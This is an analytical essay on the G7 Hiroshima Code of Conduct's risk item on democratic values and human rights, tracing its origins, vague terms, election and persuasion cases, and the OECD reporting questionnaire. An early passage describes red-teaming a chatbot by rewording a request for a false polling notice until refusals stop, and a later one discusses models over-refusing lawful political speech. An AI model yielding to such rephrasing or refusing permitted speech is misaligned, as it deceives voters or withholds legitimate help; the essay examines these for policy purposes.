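# Threats to democratic values and human rights in the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for advanced AI

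## The Code of Conduct and how it came to name threats to democracy

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code), published on 30 October 2023, is voluntary guidance for organizations that build the most capable AI systems. The first of its eleven actions asks developers to test for seven kinds of risk. The sixth is threats to democratic values and human rights, for which the Code gives two examples, disinformation and harm to privacy. Disinformation usually means false or misleading content spread to deceive, as distinct from misinformation, which is spread without that intent.

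The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it among the members in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The group has no founding treaty and cannot make law. Its members take turns holding the presidency for a year, and the country holding it hosts the leaders' summit. Ministers for digital technology and other subjects meet separately. The summits and ministerial meetings mostly produce statements, and each government decides what to do about them at home.

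### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and the leaders met in Hiroshima that May. ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier and had become, according to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a body of mostly rich countries that does policy research for its members and often for the G7. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. They called this the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted their list of possible topics, which included governance, copyright, transparency and the "response to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation". Disinformation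 was therefore on the agenda before anyone had drafted a code, but the leaders were then thinking of foreign actors, while the Code's list of risks does not use the word "foreign".

The Guiding Principles and the Code followed on 30 October. The first sets out eleven principles for organizations developing advanced AI, and the second builds on them with more detailed instructions. G7 leaders welcomed both texts in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to applying the Code. The Code's term "advanced AI systems" covers generative AI and the most advanced foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks.

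The Code's eleven actions cover the whole life of a system. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, watch for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use, publish reports on what it can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. They should adopt and disclose risk management policies, protect their models against theft and insider threats, and give users a way to recognize AI-generated content. They should also prioritize research on reducing risks, build AI that addresses problems such as climate change and global health, help develop technical standards, manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

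Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system cause harm or misbehave, is the only testing method that the Code names in Action 1. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes it as adversarial testing meant to exploit a system's deficiencies. For example, a tester concerned with elections might ask a chatbot for a false notice about polling hours, reword the request each time the chatbot refuses, and record which wording works.

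Action 7 covers content provenance, meaning marks or metadata that show where content came from and whether AI made it. A watermark is a signal inside the image, sound or text, while metadata is information attached to the file. Under the Code, the mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. How much this helps against disinformation depends on whether the mark survives copying and editing, and a file without a mark could have come from any source. The OECD wrote in 2024 that research to date suggested no method, including watermarking, could reliably detect AI-generated content.

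### Legal standing

The Code describes itself as "voluntary guidance". It contains no penalties and names no body to enforce it. Developers should follow the actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which means putting in more effort when a system poses more danger. Different jurisdictions may also implement the actions in their own ways. When the G7's digital ministers discussed the underlying principles in September 2023, they had in mind anything from legislation to voluntary commitments, or a combination. The Code is also meant as a stopgap while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

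Under the Code, states "must" abide by their obligations under international human rights law, while private companies "should" follow international standards such as the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those standards are themselves not binding law. A developer that ignored the item on democracy and human rights would therefore break no rule that the Code creates, although it might well break a national privacy or election law.

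*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) observed in February 2024 that companies had not formally signed up to the Code as they had to national commitments. The same paper counted twelve points of overlap between the Code and the transparency reports it proposed for developers, compared with thirty for the EU's AI Act. Some companies did express support. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes a November 2023 statement in which Anthropic backed the Code and promised that it would inform the company's practices, but the statement included nothing an outsider could check.

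Even supporters of the process disagree about whether a voluntary code is enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group and one of the process's partner organizations, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page records the group's request that governments turn the principles into enforceable law. The case for a voluntary code is mostly practical. Seven governments and the EU, with very different views on regulation, agreed on one within about five months of the summit, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing on a binding text in that time.

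The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review and update it as necessary. Three years later there is no sign of a revised text. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) still offers the version of 30 October 2023. The Japanese government's list of official documents, which CAIDP reproduces, has entries for 2024 and 2025 but no second edition of the Code. The revision that the G7 announced in May 2026 was to the questionnaire that developers answer about the Code. The wording of the seven risks seems unchanged since 2023.

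### Where the list of risks came from

Much of the Code derives from voluntary commitments by seven companies, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments and states that the administration would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

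Seven weeks later, on 7 September, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten draft principles for developers, several of which follow the American text almost word for word. Under both documents, for instance, developers would publish reports on capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and would use AI to address the world's or society's "greatest challenges".

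The Code's list of risks is just as plainly borrowed. The White House named five areas that companies should give attention to when red-teaming, and all five reappear in the Code in the same order.

| White House commitments, July 2023 | The Code, October 2023 | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Added nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors |
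| Cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities | Added the word "offensive"; kept the remark about defensive uses |
| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Risks to health and safety, including system interaction and tool use | Put the item under health and safety; added interference with critical infrastructure |
| Models copying themselves | Models copying themselves or training other models | Added the training of other models |
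| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Societal risks and risks to individuals and communities | Added breaches of the law, including privacy and data protection law |
| No counterpart | Threats to democratic values and human rights | New item |
| No counterpart | Chain reactions that could affect a whole city, domain of activity or community | New item |

The G7 list has two items that the White House list lacks, and the one on democracy and human rights is one of them. The words "democracy", "human rights" and "disinformation" appear nowhere else in the American commitments either. Companies did make two related commitments, one to use watermarking or provenance data on AI-generated audio and images and another to do research on protecting privacy, but neither includes testing whether a model could help someone deceive voters.

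The G7 also softened the instruction that introduces the list. The American companies undertook to give their listed risks "significant attention". Under the Code, organizations commit to devote attention to the seven risks "as appropriate", so a developer may decide that a given risk does not call for testing. However, the Code calls for testing at several points in a system's life, while the American text covers red-teaming only for major public releases of models more powerful than any then available.

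The item on threats to democratic values and human rights seems to have been drafted late. The ministers' draft of 7 September does not list risks to test for, and its first principle mentions only considering "societal risks" before deployment. In the opening paragraphs of their statement, the ministers oppose uses of AI that undermine democratic values, suppress free expression or threaten human rights. Over the next seven and a half weeks, drafters turned that general concern into a risk for developers to test for. The published texts do not show which government proposed the item.

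A survey from the same summer helps explain the choice. To prepare the ministers' discussions, the OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI and published the results on 7 September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). According to a later OECD summary, the members saw three major near-term threats: misinformation and disinformation, infringement of intellectual property rights, and breaches of privacy. Canada's Privacy Commissioner told members of parliament on 25 October that disinformation worried the G7's ministers most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). In other testimony on the same site, he said copyright came second, and exaggerated bias and discrimination came after privacy.

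The governments' concerns closely match the Code. Their first and third are the two examples in the item on democracy and human rights. Their second, copyright, went into Action 11 on data and intellectual property, and bias was already in the societal risks item that the G7 adopted from Washington. The evidence is circumstantial, but the survey's influence explains the match better than coincidence does, because the ministers received the survey and promised the Code in the same statement.

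It is less clear how reliable the ranking itself is. Only a few governments responded, and the OECD called the results a "snapshot in time" of trends in the first half of 2023, when generative AI was new to most officials. The questionnaire recorded the governments' concerns but did not measure how much disinformation AI was producing or whether any of it had changed an election.

### The process since 2023

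In December 2023 the G7 completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists its four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI (users as well as developers), the Code, and joint projects. The projects that ministers had suggested in September included research on how to tell AI-enabled misinformation and disinformation apart from other content.

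The Code promised that governments would develop ways to monitor whether organizations apply it. Under Italy's G7 presidency, an annex to the ministers' Trento Declaration of March 2024 called for "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring" only those organizations that commit voluntarily. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organizations in ten countries, according to CAIDP, and launched it in February 2025 as the Reporting Framework.

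Support among governments has spread well beyond the G7. Japan founded a Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that share the aims of the process. Its official list had reached 69 countries and the European Union by August 2026, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel Partners' Community of companies and international organizations had 52 members in October. Joining the Friends Group is voluntary and expresses agreement with the spirit of the process, so the size of its membership shows diplomatic reach but is little evidence of what any developer does.

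In its 2025 statements, under Canada's presidency, the G7 valued the process mainly as a source of trust that would help businesses adopt AI. The leaders' roadmap of June 2025 proposed using the process's results for this purpose. In December the ministers of the G7 (2025) credited the Reporting Framework with supporting user trust and noted interest in its continued use.

In 2026, under France's presidency, the G7's attention moved to security. At their meeting in Paris on 29 May, the ministers praised the revised Reporting Framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" (G7, 2026). The dangers they listed were design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Their declaration doesn't mention disinformation or democracy, and it mentions human rights only in the section on protecting minors. The closest it comes to these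 topics is a passage on AI-generated content used "to deceive and defraud", which the ministers planned to address through further expert talks on detection. Three years earlier, ministers had included risks to "individuals, society and democratic values" among the matters they wanted to manage "most immediately and urgently".

The rest of the year followed the same course. At the Evian summit in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a session on access to the most advanced models and on threats to national security (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). The leaders agreed to share data and work towards common standards for assessing AI models. The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. According to 春夏冬, the chair's statement dealt with cyber risks, loss of control over AI systems, and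 chemical, biological and radiological misuse. Japan's minister raised false information, but under the meeting's other agenda item, the protection of young people online. The statement still took the Hiroshima AI Process as its foundation and named the Reporting Framework among the existing work that governments should use.

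## What the Code means by threats to democratic values and human rights

The item on democracy and human rights is one line long and gives two examples, "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy". The G7 wrote more about several other risks on the list. For weapons, the Code describes how AI could do harm, by lowering "barriers to entry" for people who want to build them. A developer can test for this by giving novices a task with and without the model and comparing the results. The democracy item has no similar description on which a developer could base a test.

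### Two instructions of different strength

Organizations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks, which is stronger wording than the "should" found in most of the Code. But they commit to this only "as appropriate", so a company whose model writes only computer code could decide that the risk to democracy is small and run no test. Under Action 1, a developer that has found a problem should also take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk, and its systems should not pose "unreasonable risks".

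The preamble is stricter. It says organizations should not develop or deploy advanced AI "in ways that undermine democratic values" or that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It calls such conduct "not acceptable" and does not add "as appropriate". But the verb in the clause is "should" and the whole Code is voluntary, so the summary in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, overstates the G7 text by saying it "prohibits" harmful applications. The clause also concerns ways of building and using AI, so it does not condemn a model merely because someone could misuse it. For example, a chatbot that can explain a ballot measure can also write a thousand fake letters to voters.

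The two instructions fit together if developers are meant to use testing to find out whether a planned release would breach the preamble's limits. That seems the most sensible reading, but the Code does not state it, and it gives no way to measure a breach. A risk to human rights must be "substantial", but the Code sets no threshold of severity for what would "undermine" democratic values. If tests show that a model writes a convincing false election notice on one request in fifty, the Code does not help the developer decide whether to release the model, fix it first or withhold it.

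### Four terms without definitions

The Code defines none of the item's four main terms. "Human rights" is the easiest to interpret, because the preamble refers to international human rights law, and treaties list those rights. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) connects AI-driven interference in elections with four articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protect privacy (Article 17), freedom of thought (Article 18), freedom of opinion and expression (Article 19) and the right to take part in public affairs (Article 25).

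Privacy is itself a human right, and the Code lists harm to it as an example of these threats. Privacy broadly means freedom from intrusion into one's home, family and correspondence, and some control over information about oneself. The Code does not specify how much loss of privacy counts as harm.

No treaty lists democratic values the way treaties list human rights. People usually use the term to mean free and fair elections, open debate, equality before the law and a government that answers to voters. The closest the Code comes to a list is a preamble sentence on what organizations should respect, which includes democracy, human rights, the rule of law, due process, diversity and fairness. Since the sentence lists democracy and human rights separately, the drafters presumably thought the two were different, but they did not explain how.

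Disinformation, in its usual sense, requires an intent to deceive. The item uses only this term, although Action 8 uses wider ones, calling for research on avoiding "mis- and disinformation, and information manipulation". The word "facilitation" means the item also covers a model that helps a user deceive others, so the intent can be the user's alone. The word "including" means that the two examples are not exhaustive.

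The fifth item on the list, on societal risks, also mentions privacy, but there the danger is that a system will lead someone to break "applicable legal frameworks". Whether the fifth item applies to a loss of privacy therefore depends on local law, while the sixth item has no such condition. For example, a model that infers people's religion from their public posts might well break data protection law in the EU but might be legal in a country without such a law. The sixth item covers both cases, since people lose much the same privacy in each.

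The fifth and sixth items also overlap on discrimination. It is mentioned explicitly in the fifth, and it falls under the sixth because freedom from discrimination is a human right. A developer could list the same bias test under either item, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether anyone has tested for the sixth risk specifically.

### What companies are expected to do

Human rights treaties bind states, while the Code refers companies to two voluntary standards. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights even where national law requires less. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies on human rights, labor, the environment and other subjects.

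Both standards ask companies to carry out due diligence, a continuing process of finding and dealing with the harm that their business does or might do to people. The OECD applied this process to AI in guidance that it published on 19 February 2026, a date given by Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The process has six steps. For a company that sells voice-cloning software, they might look like this:

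1. The company writes respect for human rights into its policies and management systems.
2. It identifies actual and potential harms, for example by asking candidates and election officials how a cloned voice could hurt them.
3. It stops or reduces those harms, perhaps by requiring proof that the speaker has consented.
4. It tracks whether the measure works once customers are using the product.
5. It tells the public what it has done.
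6. It helps to put things right for people it has harmed, such as a candidate who wants a fake recording taken down.

Due diligence goes well beyond what the item covers. Action 1 is mostly about testing a system, whereas due diligence starts with the people the system might affect. The Code has no equivalent to the last step. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) proposes adding a means of redress, including quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.

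Advocacy groups have found gaps in the OECD guidance as well. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes it for not giving examples of the wide range of human rights harms and for not addressing governments' use and possible misuse of AI. Linis-Dinco makes a more basic complaint in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, rejecting the treatment of human rights violations as risks because the language of risk turns them into probabilities. The Code is open to the same complaint. Before a release, a developer has little choice but to think in probabilities. The objection is much stronger after release, when there are actual victims and the Code provides nothing for them.

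### Help from the other actions

Some of the Code's other actions make this item more specific. The most useful is Action 3, which says developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include details of their evaluations for "risks to human rights", the results of red-teaming and a discussion of threats to privacy, but the list does not mention democratic values. A developer can also avoid reporting a human rights evaluation by deciding that no such test is appropriate.

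Action 8 mentions democratic values as a subject for research, so a company could satisfy it by funding a university project on disinformation, without testing its own model. Provenance marks under Action 7 help address deception but little else in the item. Action 11 is fairly specific about privacy and gives engineers something they can apply. It suggests training techniques that protect personal data, and testing and fine-tuning so that systems "do not divulge confidential or sensitive data". This covers data leaking out of a model, but not someone using the model to watch people.

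### Two election cases

The G7 has not published worked examples of the item, so the applications to cases here and below are interpretation.

Voice cloning is the clearest case. The United Nations panel describes robocalls that used AI clones of a sitting head of state's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary election. Voters in New Hampshire received such calls, imitating President Biden, in January 2024. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries, 30 of which held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024.

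A voice clone that tells voters to stay at home fits every part of the Code's item: someone intends to deceive, the model makes the deception easier, and the target is the right to vote. A developer can test for this risk by trying to clone well-known politicians' voices and counting how often the product blocks the attempt. Provenance is the weak point because a person who answers the phone can't inspect a file's metadata, and an inaudible watermark helps only if the phone company or an investigator checks for it.

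Suppose a voter asks a chatbot when the polls open and gets the wrong date. Language models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, as the UN panel explains, and users often take a confident tone as a sign of reliability. Because nobody meant to deceive the voter, the error is misinformation under the usual definition and falls outside the item's first example.

An accidental error, such as a model giving a voter the wrong election date, probably falls within the Code's item on threats to democratic values and human rights. A wrong date can keep someone from voting just as a robocall can, and Action 1 covers risks "whether accidental or intentional". Such errors would need a different test, though, because red-teamers could easily miss a mistake that appears when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question. A developer would ask the model common questions about voting, in several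 languages and for many places, and check the answers against official sources. A developer that read the item as covering only "disinformation" might never do this.

### Political persuasion by chatbot

Persuasion is harder to classify, because a chatbot can change people's political views without telling them anything false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 AI models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

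Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. About 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The researchers had an AI model check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims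 but was no more persuasive. The number of claims was a better predictor of persuasiveness.

AI has since proved more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a follow-up with debaters coached by the researchers, this advantage disappeared when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, which supports the idea that AI is more persuasive because it produces more information faster. In the same series, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects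 on political behavior.

These figures probably overstate what would happen in an election campaign. The 2025 study used paid volunteers, and its researchers caution that people may not choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes a related experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with an AI model. They knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the results may not carry over to real political settings.

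If a campaign tells a chatbot to lie, the item's first example covers it. If the chatbot argues with mostly accurate claims, the item applies only if persuasion on this scale is itself a threat to democratic values, and the missing definition leaves that unclear. Campaigns exist to persuade voters, but a reasonable person could still object to a chatbot that hides whom it works for, or to a contest that goes to whoever can afford the best model. The drop in accuracy is a firmer basis for testing. A developer could instruct its model to argue for political positions, then measure how far opinions move and how many of the claims are false. The experiments show that this is possible, but the Code sets no limit for either measure.

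Testing by the largest developers would also miss persuasive systems that other people build from open models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who downloads such a model can do something similar after its developer has finished testing.

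### A government customer that refuses limits

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed over how the military could use the company's Claude models. In February, Anthropic's chief executive published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which he refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and objected to the weapons mainly because he considered today's AI too unreliable.

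The department wanted the right to "any lawful use". The department and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. The department's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei was partly concerned about practices that are legal. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

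On 3 March the secretary, Pete Hegseth, determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security. According to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the impetus was the company's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. A federal appeals court upheld the determination two to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It concerns the secretary's powers under procurement law and the Constitution, and the ruling does not settle what the Code means.

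Anthropic's refusal on surveillance is consistent with the Code, and arguably is what the Code recommends. If the government buys and analyzes the data lawfully, there may be no breach of privacy law for the fifth item to cover, but the sixth item covers harm to privacy whether or not it is legal. Under the preamble, organizations should not deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should also avoid contributing to human rights abuses by their customers.

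The government's supporters can also appeal to democracy. In a brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute objects to a supplier keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" and argues that decisions about war should be made by officials who answer to the American people. Control of the military by elected leaders is surely a democratic value. The Code provides no way to rank it against privacy, and has no guidance for a company whose government insists on a use the company objects to. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to add guidelines on governments' own use of AI, including requirements for a legal basis, oversight and redress. Such guidelines would at least have given both sides a common text to argue over.

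### The debate over breadth

The main argument for wording this item broadly is that the G7's members regulate AI in very different ways. The EU has a binding law that covers many industries, while Japan, the UK and the US have relied more on rules for particular sectors and on voluntary guidance. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the Code as a common reference point that each government can build into its own system. A precise definition of disinformation or democratic values would have been hard to agree on and might have conflicted with some members' laws on speech.

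The item's broad wording also lets it cover dangers that nobody had in mind in 2023. The United Nations panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favorable ratings to countries with tighter state control of the media, possibly because the training data included state-controlled news. An item limited to privacy and disinformation would not cover this effect, which involves no loss of privacy and, in most cases, no lie by the model's user.

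The item is too vague for anyone to show that a developer has failed to meet it. One company might test for cloned voices and another for leaks of personal data, and both could truthfully claim to have addressed threats to democratic values and human rights. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who broadly support the Code, concede that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They recommend a glossary of key terms and more concrete steps for protecting democracy and human rights.

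Vagueness could also limit lawful speech. A developer worried about disinformation but unsure what it includes may find it safest to block political satire, disputed claims about a vaccine or any request for campaign material. Officials could also cite disinformation when they press a company to suppress criticism. But the item also covers human rights, which include freedom of expression, and a model that refuses lawful political speech arguably threatens that right. Developers would therefore need to test for excessive refusals as well as harmful answers, but the Code does not mention this. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest adding explicit safeguards for free expression and dissent.

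The objection about testing seems more serious for now than the one about censorship, because little in a voluntary one-line item could force a company to censor anyone. It is also easier to fix. The G7 could keep the broad wording and attach a short list of sample tests covering deliberate deception, accidental errors about voting, and refusals of lawful speech. Governments could do this without first agreeing on a definition of democracy.

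## What the reporting questionnaire asks about these threats

Since February 2025, the OECD has given developers a common set of questions about how they apply the Code, and it publishes their answers. In the draft it tested in 2024, the OECD asked directly about the seven risks in Action 1, but it cut both that question and the list of risks before the launch. A company could therefore complete the 2025 questionnaire without mentioning democracy.

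### From the pilot to the first version

The OECD piloted the reporting questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. Each section of the pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), began with the Code's own text. The OECD printed the full list of seven risks three times, above the questions on identifying, evaluating and managing them. It first asked how the organization identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1" and reminded it to look at the list. If a company had skipped the item on democracy and human rights, the omission would have been visible, but only to the OECD, which collected the pilot answers solely to improve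 the form.

The G7 then planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes and shorten it where they overlapped. The first public version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Finding and assessing risks
2. Reducing risks and keeping information secure
3. Publishing information about AI systems
4. Internal governance and the handling of incidents
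5. Labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
6. Research on safety and on risks to society
7. Wider benefits, such as work towards the UN's development goals

Most of the questions are open-ended. In the 2025 form, the pilot's question about the Code's listed risks became question 1b, on "risks such as vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". These examples describe how harm comes about rather than the kinds of harm the Code lists. The 2025 form doesn't mention chemical weapons or self-copying models either, so it's more likely that the list was dropped to shorten the form than to avoid asking about democracy.

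### The questions that touch the item

Six of the 39 questions bear on the item most closely.

| Question | What the OECD asks | How it relates to the item |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | How the organization defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | A company could list threats to elections as a category |
| 1h | How it works with others to reduce risks, "in particular systemic risks" | Mass disinformation could count as systemic, but the form has no definition |
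| 2f | How it protects privacy and stops systems from "divulging confidential or sensitive data" | Addresses the item's second example |
| 3a | Which evaluations it publishes, including those on "risks to the enjoyment of human rights" | The form's only mention of human rights |
| 5b | Whether and how it labels or watermarks AI-generated content | Could help people recognize a fake |
| 6a | How it advances research on subjects including "bias and disinformation" | The form's only mention of disinformation |

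The words "democracy", "democratic" and "election" do not appear in the official form or in the questions that Anthropic (2025) reproduces.

Question 3a comes closest to covering these threats, but it is about what a company publishes, and it groups human rights with safety, security and societal risks in a single phrase. It also covers red-teaming results, limitations and technical documentation, and Anthropic answered in one sentence that all of it was public. The OECD's pilot questionnaire had a separate tick-box and comment field for each kind of document, which made it a little harder to answer for all of them at once.

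The wording of question 6a comes from the end of Action 1, where the Code encourages research on several subjects. Action 1 mentions disinformation twice, as a risk to test for and as a subject for research, and the OECD kept only the second mention. A company can therefore answer 6a by describing a research grant, without saying whether its own model writes convincing false election notices.

Question 2f is broad enough to cover police using a company's model to track protesters. But it appears in a section on information security, next to questions about protecting model weights and detecting insider threats, so companies are likely to answer by describing how they handle data.

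The questionnaire has no single question on whether a developer tests its chatbot on polling dates. Someone who wants to know would have to read the developer's whole report and probably follow its links. If they found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the company had run no tests or had run them and seen no reason to mention them. Comparing two companies by whether they mention elections would partly measure how each had understood the questions.

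### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. OECD (2026) names small and medium-sized firms as a particular target. The new version keeps the seven themes. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text so that readers can count how many organizations report a practice and see how each one carries it out, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains.

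Respondents also choose one or more roles, and the form marks which questions suit each role. Model developers train models, application developers build products on them, and deployers put the products to use. For a chatbot that answers questions about voting, the three might be an AI lab, a software firm and a city's election office. The distinction is useful for accidental errors, because the election office is better placed than the lab to notice a wrong polling date.

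New questions cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use software tools. The OECD asks how organizations identify the risks of these systems and whether they assess what happens when several agents interact. An agent that ran hundreds of fake accounts before an election would fall under both questions. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* argues that asking directly about agents provides a structured basis for comparing companies, and the same argument would apply to asking about disinformation.

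The first eleven questions of the new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, cover risk identification, copyright, privacy and cybersecurity, among other subjects. They include no mention of disinformation or elections. Human rights come up in three tick-boxes, each of which has a drawback for a reader interested in this item:

- **Question 2** has a box for impact assessments, with data protection and fundamental rights assessments as the two examples. A company that carries out only the first can tick it.
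- **Question 5A** lists standards that a company uses or helps develop. One is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a treaty between states. The word "democracy" appears only in this title.
- **Question 9B** has a box for restricting outputs that raise "ethical, human rights, or legal concerns", such as unauthorized deepfakes. But the question is about copyright, and the same box covers outputs that closely resemble copyrighted works.

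Question 1 of version 2.0 does mention some of the Code's other risks, giving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples of capabilities that may need extra safeguards. This fits the G7's turn towards security in 2026, and it leaves the item on democratic values and human rights at a greater disadvantage than in 2025, when the form listed none of the Code's seven risks.

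Two other changes affect the item. In question 1A, the OECD now asks how companies decide that a severe risk is "unreasonable", a term the Code leaves undefined, and invites them to give examples. A note suggests considering a harm's impact, scale and reversibility. A false voting date would be serious by that standard if it reached many people on the eve of an election, since nobody can vote after the polls close. The OECD also used to ask about "systemic risks", but now asks about risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". Loss of trust in an election result is a broad harm, but a company could reasonably decide that it isn't socio-economic and leave it out.

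European Union law is more specific. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. It also classifies systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for these models, a voluntary way to show compliance, names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that signatories must always consider, whereas the G7 Code's "as appropriate" allows developers to leave it out. The Hiroshima reports have the advantage of being public. The French organization CeSIA found that EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of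 version 2.0's questions, with strong or partial alignment for 58% of those, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. A developer could therefore reuse much of its EU paperwork in its Hiroshima report, and could choose to include its work on manipulation.

### What the OECD checks

OECD staff check that an organization is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In the site's current disclaimer, the OECD states more bluntly that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. Organizations that commit to the Code and complete a report appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list with their names and logos. The OECD warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate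 of compliance with the Code.

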